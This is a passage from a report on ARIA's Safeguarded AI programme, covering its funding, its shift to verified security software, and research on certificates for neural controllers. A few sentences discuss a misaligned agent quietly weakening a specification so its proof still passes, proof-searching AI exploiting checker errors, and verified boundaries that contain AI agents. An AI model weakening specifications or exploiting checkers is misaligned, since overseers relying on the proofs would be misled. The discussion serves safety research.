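Dalrymple divided the programme into three strands, each meant to refute a common objection. The tooling strand would address the objection that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world. The machine-learning strand would address the objection that, even with such a specification, an AI trained to satisfy it could never compete economically. The applications strand would address doubts that anybody would use such a system when mainstream AI was available. He thought success in any one strand would be valuable, but that only all three together would show a path to safe transformative AI.

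The table gives the sums in the calls for proposals, with the tooling strand's theory and software separate.

| Part of the programme | First phase | Second phase | Intended recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5m | £1.9m | 10 to 16 teams at first |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2m | None | 3 to 6 teams |
| Machine learning | £1m | £18m | Up to 5 teams, then 1 body |
| Applications | £5.4m | £8.2m | About 10 teams, then 2 to 4 |

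These sums come to about £52 million. The other £7 million presumably had to cover social and legal research and the programme's running costs.

The parts depended closely on one another, so a delay in the theory would have affected everyone else. According to the timetable in the machine-learning call, the theorists would hand over a full definition of the modelling language in September 2026. The software teams would finish implementing it in August or September 2027, and the application teams would deliver products or pilot deployments by the end of that year. This left the application teams only about four months with the finished software, although they could start on prototypes earlier.

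### One language for many kinds of model

ARIA started with theory because most of the plan depended on it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the tooling strand lists 22 funded theory projects, more than the agency had expected. Together, the projects were to produce one document, about as long as a dissertation, defining the languages in which people and AI systems would write world models, specifications, controllers and certificates.

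A shared language matters because the processes that affect safety interact. Dalrymple gave the example of an epidemic lockdown changing the demand for electricity. An epidemiologist may describe the epidemic with differential equations, while a logistics planner may prefer a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens stand for goods or tasks moving from stage to stage. A guarantee about medical supplies during an epidemic could need both in one model. ARIA listed about twenty kinds of model that it hoped to unify, including the mathematics behind large language models.

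The language also had to combine known odds, unknown odds and the possibility that a process never finishes. ARIA suggested using sets of probability distributions to represent both known and unknown odds, as in the tank example, where the chance of rising could be anything up to 1/3.

Engineers would also need to replace a detailed model with a simpler one without invalidating the proof. This works if the simpler model allows everything the detailed one does, because anything impossible in the simpler model is then impossible in the detailed one too. ARIA wanted the language to express and check such relationships. It also wanted changes to stay local, so that updating one part of a grid model, for example, would require redoing only the affected part of the certificate. ARIA had in mind a comparison with Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the basis of the database language SQL.

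Nine of the 22 project titles refer to category theory or its tools, which mathematicians use to study how structures fit together. Category theory was a natural choice for combining models, but it left much of the early work far from use in any particular power grid or hospital. Other projects were closer to verification. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham worked on supermartingale certificates, the family that includes the tank's danger score, and Alessandro Abate's team at Oxford worked on certifying AI agents.

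ARIA planned to judge the theorists partly through a confidential, twice-yearly survey on whether they were using one another's results. This was a sensible test for people building a common language, but it wouldn't measure whether engineers would use that language. Dalrymple wanted experts without mathematical training to be able to write and revise models with the finished tool. ARIA tried to make this easier by inviting applications from people who make mathematics videos and interactive tutorials. By August 2026, seven of the 22 projects had closed and 15 were still active, according to ARIA's updated list, *Safeguarded AI*. The theory projects were mostly building one component, the means of writing world models, along with some of the mathematics for the verifier.

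### Software, social questions and a new institution

The software call closed in April 2025. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), a notice for applicants, lists project lengths of 27 months for the core software and 30 months for the interfaces, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue. The core software would store each version of a model and check proofs about it. The interfaces would let people write specifications with an AI assistant, inspect examples of what a controller might do, and monitor the controller in use.

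A system that reliably satisfies whatever specification it is given will also satisfy one that ignores the people the system affects. Dalrymple therefore wanted processes for those people to help choose the specification and the acceptable risk. He first put this work in the machine-learning strand, then moved it to tooling and expected to fund two to four teams. ARIA chose six, according to its page *Safeguarded AI*. Markus Brill at Warwick was to study how to combine people's differing preferences about safety. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation worked on public deliberation about specifications, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI worked on AI that follows the law.

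One of the six, a group from Birmingham and the German research centre CISPA, studied how to verify safety while preserving privacy. This matters for the international agreement Dalrymple hoped for, because rival companies or countries would want to check one another's certificates without handing over their systems. For the same reason, he wanted the tooling to be open source and free of patent restrictions.

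He wanted the machine-learning work kept secret. AI that can find a controller for any specification can also find one for a harmful specification, so a leak could do serious damage. ARIA planned to give the whole £18 million to one non-profit body in the UK, with strong computer security and a board whose sole duty was to the public. For-profit companies and universities couldn't apply to host the work, though either could set up a separate non-profit. The body also had to find at least £3.6 million from other sources.

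To help applicants prepare, ARIA offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams of one or two full-time staff. Each team would have three and a half months to write a research plan and design an organisation, and could discuss both with Dalrymple and with Yoshua Bengio, the programme's scientific director. By the time ARIA opened the main competition in June 2025, it had funded "a handful of teams" to prepare (ARIA, 2025). It had warned from the start that it might fund nobody in the end. Dalrymple's thesis had already listed as an open question whether the UK could attract strong enough people for this strand.

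This strand was meant to produce the assistants that write models, the AI that proposes controllers and the search for certificates, which would turn a modelling language into GS AI. The new body was also meant to maintain the software after 2027. ARIA cancelled the strand late in 2025.

### Nine applications

ARIA issued the applications call in August 2024, well before there were any tools to apply, because it wanted to learn early what users needed (*Safeguarded AI*, 2024). It offered £5.4 million for pilot projects of 12 to 15 months and planned to choose two to four fields for a second phase. The call lists that phase at £8.4 million in one place and £8.2 million in another. The stretch goal was for an operator to use a Safeguarded AI system in its ordinary work by 2028, which would have been the highest degree of uptake.

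ARIA looked for fields that scientists already understood well and that were difficult mainly because they had many interacting parts. It also required that unreliability was keeping AI out of the field and that an existing method could serve as a baseline. These criteria made the world model as easy as possible to write, which was reasonable for a first demonstration. But success would have been weak evidence that the approach could work in fields where scientists disagree or people behave unpredictably.

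Verified software met the criteria too, but ARIA left it out on the grounds that the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. ARIA later reversed this choice and made cybersecurity the focus.

By April 2025, ARIA had chosen nine teams. In the first phase, they would draft models and specifications by hand, collect data and design tests, because the AI tools for doing more didn't exist yet. A complete gatekeeper was not due at this stage.

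ARIA's main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes one of the nine projects, SAILS, which dealt with the supply of biopharmaceuticals. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH led it. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains. It then built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the uses of Safeguarded AI that looked most promising.

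Medicine supply suits the framework well. A batch of medicine passes through manufacture, quality checks, storage and transport, and a world model could represent these stages and the possible delays at each. A specification might limit the chance that a hospital runs out of a drug. The applications call had suggested basing specifications for medicines on public health instead of profit. The AI would propose production and delivery plans, and the gatekeeper would reject any plan without a proof that it kept the risk of shortages within the specified limit.

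SAILS seems to have reached the first of these steps. ARIA reported that the team was working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools that would cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. It did not report that any of these tools had been certified, or that any company was using a certified tool to make decisions. So SAILS built one component, a world model, and the interviews give some reason to think it describes real problems in the industry.

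Researchers at Oxford led two of the other projects, which the university described in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. Published results from either are hard to find, so for now readers can judge them only on their plans.

SAGEflex, led by Thomas Morstyn with Jakob Foerster, concerned the millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries that will join Britain's grid. Small changes in when they draw power could free as much energy as several large power stations produce, but a central controller would struggle to manage them all. The team wanted to use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device learns to make its own decisions in cooperation with the others. Network operators haven't adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. The project was to produce safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and a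 software platform for comparing solutions. It concentrated on specifying and testing controllers, which are necessary steps towards certifying them.

The other project, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, was about AI that automates business processes. The researchers planned to model the processes probabilistically and analyse the AI with PRISM, a program that calculates how likely an event is in such a model. They would then compare the results with safety benchmarks and try the method with companies. The plan combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, so it is closer to the full design than SAGEflex. But it was meant to assess AI systems that already automate such work, and the university's description doesn't mention a gatekeeper that would stop one from acting.

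## How Safeguarded AI changed course

Between the autumn of 2025 and the spring of 2026, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand of Safeguarded AI and the second phase of the applications strand, appointed a new director and rewrote the programme's thesis. It kept the £59 million budget and the planned finish at the end of 2027. In 2024, ARIA had planned to demonstrate an AI-trained controller running a physical system under a certificate. By May 2026, it wanted first to demonstrate secure software that AI agents had helped to write and prove correct.

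### Two cancellations and a handover

ARIA first cancelled the £18 million machine-learning award. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November. He had told Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that the competition would more likely than not end without a winner. The technology officer suggested stopping it immediately. Dalrymple hadn't realised he could do that so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. ARIA had set the deadline at 1 October 2025, so it decided before then unless it had moved the date.

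Dalrymple expected no winner because he now saw much less value in a dedicated team. He thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. He didn't say that the applicants were weak, and ARIA stopped before all the applications were due, so his 2024 doubt about whether Britain could attract strong enough people for this work was never resolved.

In early 2026, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications, which would have funded certified AI in cyber-physical systems, where software interacts with equipment or other physical processes. ARIA let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. Cybersecurity became the main subject of the applications strand.

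Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director. ARIA presented the change as routine in *Term-limited by design*, published on 30 April 2026. ARIA's directors usually serve three years, with a possible extension of two, and Dalrymple had served almost three. This explanation is plausible, and nothing in his own account suggests that he opposed the new direction.

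It is less clear who directed the programme at the end of 2026. ARIA listed Ammann as Programme Director in mid-October. Its team list of 2 December had nobody in that role, but that doesn't establish that she had left. ARIA still displayed the notice of her appointment on the same page and named no successor.

### ARIA's reasons

The case for dropping the machine-learning award rested on Dalrymple's forecast that ARIA would no longer need to train specialised systems to use its tools. He told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected at that point. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, had also exceeded expectations for the last four or five models.

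The forecast has held up fairly well for writing code and proofs. Ammann gave an example in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a 2026 letter encouraging researchers to apply to the programme. The nonprofit behind Lean used general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. It also proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. In the new thesis, ARIA cited the MirrorCode experiment, in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. The experimenters estimated that the job would take human engineers between two and seventeen weeks.

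But the machine-learning strand's AI was also supposed to train controllers for physical systems and help experts write world models, and neither example tests those abilities. The strand was also meant to create a secure non-profit institution to keep dangerous capabilities from leaking, and better commercial models can't replace that institution. The evidence for the forecast is therefore strongest for software, the field ARIA chose next.

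ARIA gave a different reason for cancelling the second phase of applications. It said the original aim was to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that would be much less risky than general access through a chat interface. This would have mattered most if developers had held back their high-risk models, because a gatekeeper could then have offered a safe way to release them. ARIA had hypothesised that such models might not become openly available, but now considered this false.

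ARIA attributed this to the speed of AI progress, but companies decide whether to release their models, within whatever limits governments set, so the reason is at least partly political. ARIA also drew a broader conclusion than this supports. If developers are already releasing such models, a demonstration in 2027 comes too late to influence those releases, but an electricity company would still benefit from a certified controller. And the release of some high-risk models doesn't show what developers will do with more dangerous ones.

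The third reason was openly political. Ammann wrote in the new thesis that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so ARIA would concentrate on making society more resilient. She gave no evidence for this judgement. She referred readers to the November interview for a discussion of the changes, but in it Dalrymple discussed AI progress and cyberattacks and didn't mention international agreement.

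If she is right, this removes much of the original reason for the programme. In Dalrymple's two-player game, building safely is worthwhile only for a player who expects the other to do the same. Secure software is useful without that cooperation. A water company that installs a verified firewall is better protected whether or not anyone in another country installs one.

The engineering forecast is a reasonable case for cancelling the machine-learning award, but not for making power grids and medicine supply wait. That decision depended more on the political judgements and on time. Dalrymple told ARIA that the programme had to make an impact sooner and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. He already had a first product in mind, a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these systems' connections have moved from dedicated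 wires to the internet.

### Tools for fleets of AI agents

Ammann published the new thesis in May 2026. It starts from the problem that AI agents write software faster than anyone can verify it. She expected the same gap to open in other areas of engineering, in science and in decision-making. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tooling strand, which would build open-source software that large numbers of AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs in parallel. It also renumbered the strands, so "TA2" means machine learning in its older documents and applications in the newer ones.

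The theorists still have to define a common modelling language. The bigger change is in the software that will store and check what the agents write.

Most existing proof tools are designed for a person editing text files. ARIA wants to store each program, specification and proof as a structured object that an AI can search and take apart. Each agent would work on its own copy, so thousands of attempts could run in parallel, and the system would merge the results later. If two changes conflicted, the system would identify the requirement they violated together, whereas today's version-control systems usually show only which lines of text differ. It would also record failed attempts.

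Ammann calls the central feature "proof-aware writes". An ordinary database can reject an entry that breaks a simple rule, such as a negative number of items in stock. The new one could also reject an entry without a valid proof.

Suppose such a database holds the water tank's model and a rule that the probability of overflow from level 1 must be at most 1 in 500. In the model, the probability that the level rises each minute is at most 1/3. One agent proposes a stronger pump, which would raise that maximum to 2/5. The old certificate doesn't cover the change, and no new one can, because the probability of overflow could reach about 0.9%. The database rejects the entry. Another agent proposes a wider drain, which lowers the maximum to 3/10. The old certificate already covers this change, so the database accepts it. If a third agent adds a fact about a different tank, the database doesn't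 have to check this one again.

Certificates found by neural networks would go into the same store as the models they apply to. When a certificate failed its check, the system would keep the counterexample and use it in the next search. As in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the search would not need to be trusted, because a trusted checker would verify each certificate.

The database could keep unproved designs out of the library, but it wouldn't control what the agents that wrote them did elsewhere.

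People would still have to check the specifications and assumptions, where most of the remaining errors would be. ARIA is funding interfaces that draw attention to unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so a small team could supervise many agents. ARIA doesn't assume anyone should trust the agents blindly, but Ammann acknowledged that their usefulness depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. One open question she listed was whether ARIA should assume frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

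Dalrymple's design kept the most capable AI inside a secure box, whereas Ammann encouraged applicants to use whatever AI they could get, so alignment matters in a different way here. A proof checker will reject a misaligned agent's false proof, but it will accept a valid proof of a specification that the agent has quietly weakened. The zlib theorem shows how easily a specification can leave something out, because a program that never compresses anything also returns the original data every time.

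### The precedent: HACMS and seL4

ARIA's main evidence that verified software can withstand determined attackers is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built formally verified control software for real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and Ammann wrote in SoTA Letters that expert attackers could not break it. Kathleen Fisher led HACMS and was due to become ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. Dalrymple was already citing HACMS as a precedent before she took over.

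One of the verified components was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. If it works correctly, an attacker who takes over one program can't simply reach into the others. A proof about a few thousand lines of code can therefore limit the damage from bugs in much larger, unverified programs.

HACMS is good evidence that formal verification can stop skilled attackers on real machines. It is much weaker evidence that people can do this widely, because verification takes so much labor. According to ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals, verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. CompCert, a verified compiler, needed about 100,000 lines of proof and six person-years. At seL4's rate, a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years, and ARIA warns that the effort has scaled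 poorly as systems grow.

ARIA hopes that AI will remove most of this cost, partly because of the benchmark results for Dafny, Rust and Lean that Tegmark had quoted. The benchmark gave the models 12,504 ready-made specifications, but a team securing a real system has to write its own. Success on separate tasks also doesn't show how the effort will grow when thousands of functions depend on one another.

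HACMS is also better evidence for the new programme than for the old one. It involved conventional software, whose code people can inspect and whose intended behaviour they can state. Dalrymple's original design required guarantees for neural controllers in uncertain surroundings, which HACMS did not attempt to provide.

### The cybersecurity call

On 20 May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million for teams to build and verify security software. Defenders currently have to secure every entry point because an attacker needs only one working chain of weaknesses, and AI is making those weaknesses easier to find. ARIA cited Claude Opus 4.6, which had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security.

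Finding and fixing such flaws helps, but attackers can use the same models, and defenders need time to install each fix. ARIA wanted to rule out whole classes of flaw in advance. It restricted the claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to running code. If someone can specify everything the code is allowed to do and prove that it does nothing else, an attacker who can only send it data has nothing to exploit.

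The restriction excludes tricking employees, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers' software and reading secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. ARIA estimated that pure-cyber attacks account for 30% to 40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave more than half of the total untouched.

ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. An independent "red team" would get £2 million to £3 million to attack that software. The work runs in eight-week sprints. A blue team has six weeks to build a component and prove its security properties. The red team then attacks it for a week, and in the last week the blue team studies the attack report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

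A team that starts on 1 September 2026 and finishes in November 2027 has time for seven or eight sprints. ARIA expected each team to have two to four people and to budget up to £200,000 per sprint for computing, so computing could take around half of a typical grant.

One of ARIA's sample targets is the control plane for WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections between devices that many organisations use to build private networks over the internet. The control plane is separate software that controls which devices may connect and gives them the settings they need. A team would model it together with an attacker who can tamper with its messages, try to enrol an unauthorised device, or take over a legitimate one. The team would then prove that the control plane meets its specification, which requires that only authorised devices can find and reach the resources that the organisation's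 policy allows them, even as devices join, change keys or lose access.

A proof would cover the control plane's decisions in all these cases. It would assume that WireGuard's encrypted connection works and that the organisation gives identities to the right people. A fraudster who persuaded an administrator to issue them an identity would get in, even though the proof was valid.

The red team can look for gaps of this kind. It watches the blue teams during the six weeks of building, so it has more than a week to find weak assumptions. A successful attack might reveal a missing requirement, unrealistic assumptions about the attacker or a flaw in a component that the blue team assumed was sound. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the red team may have missed something. ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, which lets outsiders look for the same gaps.

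The call's other targets included browsers, operating systems, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers. ARIA worried that AI systems searching for proofs would find errors in the checkers and exploit them. It ruled out projects that would only build tools, and asked applicants for a realistic route to actual use.

### Eight projects

ARIA chose eight projects and raised the total funding to £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. According to ARIA, the projects cover both hardware and software, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. If the teams started on schedule, only one round of attacks was complete by early December 2026. ARIA's overview at that time included no test results, so it was too early to judge whether AI had made verification much cheaper.

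The sums ARIA announced add up to about £66 million, which is about £7 million more than the programme's whole budget. They include about £26 million for the original calls, which covered theory, software, the first machine-learning phase and the first applications phase. Another £18 million was for tooling and £22 million was for cybersecurity. ARIA may have spent less than it first planned, or some of the £18 million may have gone to the cybersecurity projects.

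ARIA also kept looking for more teams. In May it expected to review further applications about once a month, but Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for the round that opened on 4 September describes quarterly reviews. Applications closed on 31 October, and applicants were due to get decisions by 30 November. ARIA expected to fund only a small number this way and said it might fund none. In mid-November, it had yet to set dates for the next round. The original plan allowed at least ten months per project, and teams from a later round would struggle to fit that in before the programme ends.

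### What the guarantee covers now

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a gatekeeper AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application. Most of the cybersecurity work uses AI for a different purpose, as the table shows.

| | Original design | Cybersecurity work |
|---|---|---|
| What people model | A real process, such as a power grid, and its uncertainties | A program's behaviour and what an attacker can do |
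| What they specify | Usually a limit on the probability of harm | Security properties, such as who may reach a resource |
| What they prove | That a controller meets the limit in the modelled process | That code has those properties against the modelled attacker |
| What the AI does | Trains the controller, which then runs the system | Helps write the code and find the proof |

The modelling is easier in the new work because engineers designed the program and can inspect it, while a grid also depends on weather, equipment and millions of customers. Much still depends on whether the attacker model includes the attacks people will try. The specifications are often simpler too. For example, a rule that no unauthorised device may connect doesn't require a figure for acceptable risk, so there is less argument about whose risk counts.

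The biggest difference is what the guarantee covers. In the original design, it was to cover a controller trained by the powerful AI in the box, but not that AI itself. The controller was also an AI system and would go on making decisions after deployment. In most of the cybersecurity work, the guarantee covers conventional code. The AI that helped write the code has no guarantee of its own and needn't be involved once the code is running.

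Containing AI agents is closer to the 2024 idea. Such a project could prove that an agent can't get past certain software boundaries, whatever it tries. But as with Royce Moon's containment work, the guarantee would cover only those boundaries.

On the scale used here, the cybersecurity teams are mainly building verifiers, with small models and specifications attached. The tooling teams are building a language for world models and software for checking proofs. A deployed firewall would be useful, but it would count as a deployed GS AI system only if it also controlled an AI's actions according to a model of their effects.

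ARIA's thesis still includes the original applications in energy, supply chains and medical devices, and still describes a certified combination of main controller, monitor and backup controller. Ammann intended to move towards such systems as the tools matured, and was considering another funding call in 2027. Any team it funded would have less than a year to build such a system before the programme ends.

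## Certificates for neural controllers

In 2026 ARIA postponed work on certified controllers for physical systems, but control engineers and computer scientists had been building small ones since before Safeguarded AI existed. In their approach, a neural network called the controller reads the state of a system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and chooses what to do. A second function, the certificate, gives every state a score, like the danger score for the water tank. A checker then proves that the score moves in the right direction wherever the controller takes the system.

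Research on certificates for neural controllers is the formal-methods work closest to the whole GS AI design, because it combines a learned policy, a mathematical model of what the policy's actions do, a stated property and a proof. However, the systems it models are mostly simple.

### Three kinds of certificate

A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target state. Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x), which already includes the controller's behaviour, and the target is x*. A function V is a Lyapunov function if V(x*) = 0 and, at every other state,

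V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0

The second expression is the rate at which the score changes as the system moves. The score behaves like the energy of a ball rolling around a bowl with friction. That energy keeps falling, can't go below zero, and reaches zero only at the bottom of the bowl.

A barrier function proves that a system never enters an unsafe region, whether or not it settles anywhere. The function, B, must be at most zero at every permitted starting state and above zero at every unsafe state. Wherever B is zero, it must be falling as the system moves. A system that starts in a permitted state therefore can't reach an unsafe one, because B would have to rise through zero on the way.

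Supermartingale certificates extend both ideas to systems with random disturbances, where the score may rise in any one step but must not rise on average. The safety version requires the score to be never negative, at most 1 at the start, and at least some number λ in every unsafe state. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1/λ. Dividing the tank's danger score by its starting value puts it in this form, with a score of 1 at the start and 512 at the overflow.

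A controller can stay safe by doing nothing useful, so researchers also wanted to prove that the system reaches its target. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced a certificate for reaching a target while avoiding the unsafe region. It adds to the safety certificate the condition that, until the system reaches the target, the score must fall on average by at least a fixed amount per step. The score can't go below zero, so it can't keep falling forever, and the system must eventually reach either the target or the unsafe region. The probability that it reaches the unsafe region is at most 1/λ.

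Each of these conditions concerns a single moment or step, so a checker can reach a conclusion about the distant future without simulating it. But the checker must prove that the conditions hold at every state in a continuous space, which testing a finite number of sample points cannot do.

### Searching for a certificate

There is no general method for constructing a Lyapunov function for most nonlinear systems. In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), Abate, Ahmed and colleagues trained a neural network to serve as one. Their method alternates between a learner, which adjusts the network until the Lyapunov conditions hold at a set of sample points, and a checker, which searches for any state where they fail. If the checker finds one, the program adds it and some random nearby points to the samples and retrains the network. The loop ends when the checker proves that no such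 state exists.

A simplified version of their own example shows the loop at work. The system has two state variables, which change at the rates

dx/dt = −x + xy and dy/dt = −y

and the task is to find a Lyapunov function that works throughout a circle of radius 100 around the origin. Suppose the learner considers only functions of the form V = x² + c·y², so it has one number, c, to choose. The score then changes at the rate

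2x²(y − 1) − 2c·y²

The learner starts with c = 1. The checker returns the point x = 10, y = 2, where the rate is 200 − 8 = 192, so the score is rising. The score falls at that point only if c is above 25, so the learner sets c to 30. The checker then returns x = 90, y = 2, where the rate is 16,200 − 240 = 15,960. c must now be above 2,025, so the learner sets it to 2,500.

This time there is no counterexample. If y is at most 1, neither term is positive, and both are zero only at the origin. If y is greater than 1, then y − 1 is at most y²/4 and x² is below 10,000, so the first term is less than 5,000y². The second term is −5,000y², so the total is negative. The real program used a network with two hidden neurons that can represent this function, and it also needed three rounds and two counterexamples.

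The proof doesn't cover the whole circle. The score falls everywhere in the circle, but a system that starts near the edge might leave it and reach states that nobody has checked. The guarantee holds for starting points inside the largest contour of V that fits in the circle, which here is an ellipse stretching 100 units along x and 2 along y. This system settles from every starting point, but the certificate doesn't prove that. A system's region of attraction is the set of starting states from which it settles, and much recent work tries to enlarge the part that a certificate can cover.

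The checker in the 2020 work was an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves there are none. It is sound, meaning it never approves a false certificate, but Abate and colleagues couldn't guarantee that the loop would ever finish. In their tests, a certificate network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons took 11 seconds for a circle of radius 10 and about six minutes for a radius of 500. A network with two layers, of 100 and 50 neurons, took 10 seconds for the smaller circle but ran out of time at a radius of 100. The systems certified in these tests had no neural controller. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) extended the method to barrier functions.

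*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) used a similar train-and-check procedure to verify chip designs. On 194 standard problems, the prototype completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial tool within a given time limit of up to five hours, and it beat one academic tool by 60%. This is good evidence that neural certificates can compete with mature methods outside toy problems. But the researchers didn't have to build a world model, because a chip's design already describes its logic exactly, and the system they certified was not an AI.

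### What researchers have certified

Li, Zhong and colleagues trained a neural controller together with its Lyapunov function in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025). They found that the counterexample loop needs a good starting point. For a cart that balances a pole, the loop alone never produced a controller that passed any of their tests. A preliminary training stage alone produced controllers that worked in simulation but had no valid proof. Running the preliminary stage and then the loop produced a formally verified controller in all five training runs. The certified region of attraction was about 330 times larger than the previous best.

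During training, they looked for counterexamples with a fast numerical search, which can miss some. For the final proof, they used α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. The table shows the results.

| System | State variables | What they established | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simple systems, including a pendulum | 2 | Proof that the system moves close to its target and stays there | 3 to 4 seconds |
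| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | The same proof | 21 hours |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof only that it stays within a certain region | 58 hours |
| Two other aircraft models | 6 | No proof, but the search found no counterexample | – |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof, but a million simulated flights all converged | – |

The 12-variable drone shows the difference between testing and proof. Every simulated flight ended where it should, yet longer searches often still found states where the Lyapunov condition failed. The controller may have been good and the certificate wrong, or there may have been rare starting states from which the drone would not recover. Successful flights, however many, can't show which explanation is right.

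Li and colleagues worked in continuous time, where the checker has to bound the product of two complicated expressions, the slope of the certificate and the motion of the system. If the controller acts in separate steps, the checker only has to compare the score before and after each step, which is easier. The tools have also become much faster. On one of the two-variable systems, the solver that earlier researchers commonly used took 11 hours to complete a proof that α,β-CROWN completed in four seconds. On the cart, the older solver returned no answer.

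### Why more variables cost so much

A checker can't examine a continuous space point by point, so it divides the space into boxes and proves the condition for each box at once. Suppose it divides each variable's range into 100 parts and checks a million boxes a second. Two variables then give 10,000 boxes, which take a hundredth of a second to check. Four variables give 100 million boxes and take about two minutes, six give a trillion and take 12 days, and twelve give 10²⁴ and take some 30 billion years.

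Real checkers avoid most of this work by starting with a few large boxes. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The checker computes guaranteed limits on the condition over each box, accepts any box where the condition certainly holds, and splits the others along their longest side. This concentrates the computation where the condition comes close to failing. The number of state variables still appears as an exponent in the analysis, so better pruning delays the rapid growth in computation but does not remove it.

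Larger controllers make the problem worse because the limits that a checker computes loosen with each layer of the network, and looser limits force more splitting. The looseness also builds up over time when the property concerns many steps, because the checker may lose track of how one step's errors relate to the next. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write that methods that split cases precisely don't scale to large networks, while faster methods that pass limits through the network lose too much precision. Their algorithm combines the two and refines its models of the controller and the physical system together. They report large improvements over earlier solvers, but they still call scalability "the central obstacle" and write that the best solvers can't yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

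Work on the checkers continued to the end of 2026. *Hyperlyve* (November 2026) aims to provide exact Lyapunov certification for deep ReLU networks, which are linear within each of many separate regions. Exact methods avoid the looseness of approximate ones, but the number of regions can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

The power grids and supply chains that ARIA originally had in mind have thousands of variables or more. No plausible hardware improvement would let a checker divide up a space that large directly, so certifying such a system requires splitting the problem first.

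### Dividing the task

*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), by Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, tests one way of splitting a problem. An agent has to cross a floor of nine rooms from one corner to the opposite corner without touching a wall, while random noise disturbs every step. The state has only two variables, which give the agent's position. Even so, a single neural policy trained for the whole journey sometimes hit a wall, and the researchers' procedure couldn't certify any probability of success.

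They then broke the journey into trips between rooms and trained a separate policy and certificate for each trip, with a four-hour limit for each. Each trip ends in a small region where the next one may begin, so the guarantees can be chained. The best route had three trips, with certified success rates of at least 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying these gives a guarantee of about 33% for the whole journey.

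That was progress, since the direct method had produced no guarantee. But the proof still allows the agent to fail two times in three, and no developer would deploy a system on that basis. The policy seems to perform much better than its certificate guarantees, because none of the trajectories the researchers plotted touched a wall. Longer tasks also need a higher guarantee for each trip, because the probabilities multiply. A 99% guarantee over three trips requires about 99.7% for each trip, and over a hundred trips it requires about 99.99% for each.

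The researchers reduced this problem with a tighter calculation. If the score shrinks by a constant factor per step on average, and no single step can raise it very far, then it would take many steps to reach the danger level, and its average keeps shrinking in the meantime. With figures typical of the nine rooms, the same certificate that used to limit the risk to 1% now limits it to about 0.13%.

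### Composing Lyapunov functions

The nine-rooms method divides a task into consecutive stages. A power grid has many parts that operate at once and affect one another, so certifying it requires combining certificates for the parts into one for the whole. Capucci and Myers (2026) worked out the mathematics for this in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists have used for decades, each part's certificate guarantees certain properties of its outputs, provided that its inputs meet stated assumptions.

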